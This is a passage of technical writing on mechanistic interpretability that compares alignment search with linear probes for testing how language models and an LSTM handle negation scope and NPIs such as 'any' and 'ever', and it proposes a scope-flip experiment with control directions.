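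Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT trained to judge inferences such as the one from "The people are not playing sitars" to "The people are not playing instruments". The candidate algorithm had one variable for whether "not" was present and another for whether the first noun entailed the second. In the ninth layer, the results of swaps matched the algorithm's on every pair used to learn the rotation. However, the researchers could split the entailment variable almost perfectly into two representations, one for each noun, which showed that the model had stored the nouns rather than the relation between them. A successful swap for scope could be misleading in the same way if the direction combined a signal for "not" with a signal for the current clause.

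The experiment does not test scope, because the critical noun was within the scope of "not" in every sentence that contained "not". A variable for the presence of "not" would therefore behave exactly like a variable for scope.

### NPI licensing in the Pythia models

*CausalGym* compares a linear probe with alignment search on 29 linguistic tasks, four of which involve NPIs. The tasks use pairs like "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" and "The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown", where the next word should be "any" after "no" and "some" after "the". With "ever", the alternative is "never". Each method supplies a single direction, and the experiment swaps the component along it between the two sentences. The score is a log odds ratio,

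$$
\log\left(\frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} \cdot \frac{P'(y_s)}{P'(y_b)}\right),
$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right next words for the base and the source, $P$ is the probability before the swap and $P'$ the probability after it. A score of 0 means that the swap had no effect. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 4 means that it multiplied the odds in favour of the source's word by about 55.

The scores below are for the largest model tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Each score is an average over the model's layers, using the most effective position in each layer.

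| NPI and relative clause | Alignment search | Linear probe | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| any, "that has helped the taxi driver" | 10.46 | 3.73 | 4.03 |
| any, "that the taxi driver has helped" | 11.13 | 3.85 | 4.14 |
| ever, "that has helped the taxi driver" | 14.01 | 6.09 | 6.02 |
| ever, "that the taxi driver has helped" | 15.05 | 6.75 | 6.91 |

Random directions scored 0.01 or less. The probe's direction had about as much effect as replacing the whole vector at that position, which is good evidence that this model uses the information the probe detects when it predicts an NPI.

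Alignment search scored more than twice as high as replacing the whole vector. This is suspicious because the whole vector contains everything the model normally passes on at that position. The search has probably found a direction that pushes the prediction harder than any real sentence would. Results for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, support this. In one of the tasks with "ever", that model gave the right word the higher probability in only 38 per cent of cases, which is worse than guessing. The probe's direction scored 0.10 there, as one would expect of a model that has not learned the pattern, but alignment search scored 5.50.

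To measure how much of the effect comes from the method's own power, *CausalGym* repeats the experiment with arbitrary answers, "dog" and "give", in place of the real ones, and subtracts the resulting score from the original. After this subtraction, alignment search drops to between 0.73 and 1.55 on the four NPI tasks in the largest model, while the probe scores between 4.13 and 7.31. A large effect from alignment search is therefore weak evidence on its own, although the direction it finds may still be right, since a method that can learn arbitrary answers may also have found the real mechanism.

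*CausalGym* also tracks how NPI licensing develops as the one-billion-parameter model trains. After 1,000 training steps, swaps mainly have an effect at the main verb and the NPI position. The auxiliary "has" becomes important in the middle layers after 2,000 steps, and so does "that" after 3,000. The paper concludes that the model learns the mechanism in discrete stages, but the stages are a thousand steps apart, so each could have developed gradually over several hundred steps. The model seems to learn a direct link from "no" to the NPI before it adds the intermediate steps of the mechanism.

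In all four tasks, "no" begins the sentence and licenses the NPI. None of the tasks has a "no" inside the relative clause, so the scores show that the models use information about a licensor, but they don't show whether the models stop using it when the scope ends.

### States the network never reaches

A swap combines parts of two natural states, and the result may be unlike any state the network normally enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all the natural states for some category lie on or inside a circle of radius $r$, and two of them are at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ relative to the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.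 They also measured the problem in real models, where three common methods, including a version of alignment search, all produced states outside the usual range.

This matters because an unnatural state can activate parts of the network that normally play no role. Grant and colleagues cite work from 2023 by Makelov and colleagues on how this can mislead alignment search. A small example shows the problem. Suppose unit A is 1 inside a scope and 0 outside it but has no effect on predictions. Unit B strongly affects "any" but is always 0. Neither unit makes the network use scope. Now swap along the direction halfway between them, $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $h_b = (0, 0)$ and $h_s = (1, 0)$, the formula gives

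$$
h' = (0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1, 1) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).
$$

Unit B is now one half, and the probability of "any" changes. The experimenter would conclude that the network uses scope, but it never does on real sentences.

Grant and colleagues argue that leaving the natural range does not always matter. A change $v$ does not affect the output of the next weight matrix $W$ if $Wv = 0$. Whether a deviation is harmful also depends on the claim being made, because a change that has no effect on the final output could still mislead someone studying the layers in between. They propose adding a penalty to alignment search to keep the altered states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the deviation without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

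Restricting the search to a linear rotation is another safeguard. Grant and colleagues also cite Sutter and colleagues, who argue that under certain assumptions a sufficiently powerful non-linear search can match any algorithm to a network, in which case a successful match would be no evidence of what the network does.

### Correct processing and a wrong answer

A network can also use information correctly and still give the wrong answer, because another part of the network outweighs the part that used it. *How Language Models Process Negation* tests six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and the same prompt with "cannot". The models often continued the negated prompt with "bird". Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on 50.5 per cent of the negated prompts, and Mistral-7B did so on 45.2 per cent, no better than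 guessing. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right answer in 97.4 per cent of pairs for Llama and 95.1 per cent for Mistral.

The paper traces the errors to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur with the negated concept. The test restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8 per cent for Llama and 65.9 per cent for Mistral. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because they use the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts.

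In earlier layers of the same two models, attention first moves information about "not" to the word it negates. The models then process the negation in two ways. They build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", and they suppress the concept of gas. Building the representation plays the larger role.

A test of scope should measure how far an intervention shifts the odds of "any" and "ever", because counting only correct answers would miss shifts too small to make either the most probable word.

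### A scope flip for the LSTM

To test whether the model uses scope information, an experimenter can find the direction that separates words inside the scope from words after it, flip the state along that direction at one word, and measure the predictions at later words. Flipping the network's final hidden state and checking only the next prediction would show nothing new, because the effect follows directly from the output weights, which Jumelet and colleagues already compared with a probe in 2021. The flip also has to change the memory cells, or the network will restore the old value, so the 2018 probe is unsuitable.

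The design needs openings in which the word to edit is equally far from "not":

- Scope open: "The senators did not say they could have"
- Scope ended: "The senators who did not vote today could have"
- No negation: "The senators did say they could have"

The experiment then has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the 1,300 memory-cell values of both layers to separate words inside a scope from words after it. The training sentences should use other verbs, match the distance from "not", and include scopes without an NPI. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1 and call it $a$.
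2. Stop the network after "could" and replace the cells $c$ with $c' = c + (m - a \cdot c)\,a$, where $m$ is the average value of $a \cdot c$ at that position in sentences of the opposite kind. Using an average from real sentences keeps the edit within the natural range along $a$.
3. Recompute the hidden states as $\tanh(c') \odot o$, with the output gates $o$ unchanged, and let the network continue reading.

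After "have", measure the log odds of "ever" against "often". Then add "received" and measure "any" and "some", each against "the". If the network uses scope, the edit should have these effects:

| Opening | Edit at "could" | "ever" | "any" | "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope open | from inside to after | falls | falls | rises slightly |
| Scope ended | from after to inside | rises | rises | falls slightly |
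| No negation | towards inside | depends on how the network stores scope | same as "ever" | little change |

The effect on "some" should be small because "some" is acceptable under a negation in a higher clause, and the network responded less consistently to licensors before "some" even in simple sentences. The opening without negation helps show how the network stores scope. If one variable is enough to license an NPI, pushing that variable towards "inside" should make "ever" more probable even though no licensor has occurred. If the network stores "not" and the current clause separately, and the probe has found only the clause, the edit should have no effect in this opening.

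Let $L$ be the log odds of "ever" against "often". The size of the effect is the share of the natural difference that the edit reproduces:

$$
\tau = \frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{base}}}
$$

Here $L_{\text{base}}$ comes from the opening before the edit and $L_{\text{other}}$ from the unedited opening with the opposite scope. A value near 0 means this direction has no influence on "ever", and a value near 1 means it accounts for the whole difference. A value well above 1 would suggest an unnatural state. The formula works only if the network clearly favours "ever" more when the scope is open than when it has ended. If a "not" whose scope has ended helps "ever" just as much, the edit has no difference to transfer.

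The same edit along other directions would test rival explanations:

| Control direction | What a similar effect on "ever" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random directions along which natural states vary equally | Any disturbance of this size is enough |
| Inside or after the phrase that follows "often" | Phrase boundaries matter, with or without negation |
| Sentences with or without "not", at the same distance | The network responds to an earlier "not" even after its scope has ended |
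| Scope labels shuffled among words equally far from "not" | Distance explains the result |

The edit should also not disrupt unrelated predictions. After "could have", for instance, "received" should remain much more probable than "receive". If the edit disrupts that preference too, a change in the probability of "ever" is weak evidence about scope.

If the flip has no effect, the network may still use scope in a form that the probe did not find. Researchers could then use alignment search to look for a direction that transfers the difference in "ever", with a penalty on unnatural states. They should test this direction on "any", with verbs that did not occur in the search, because a direction that only forces "ever" would be less likely to change "any" in the right sentences.
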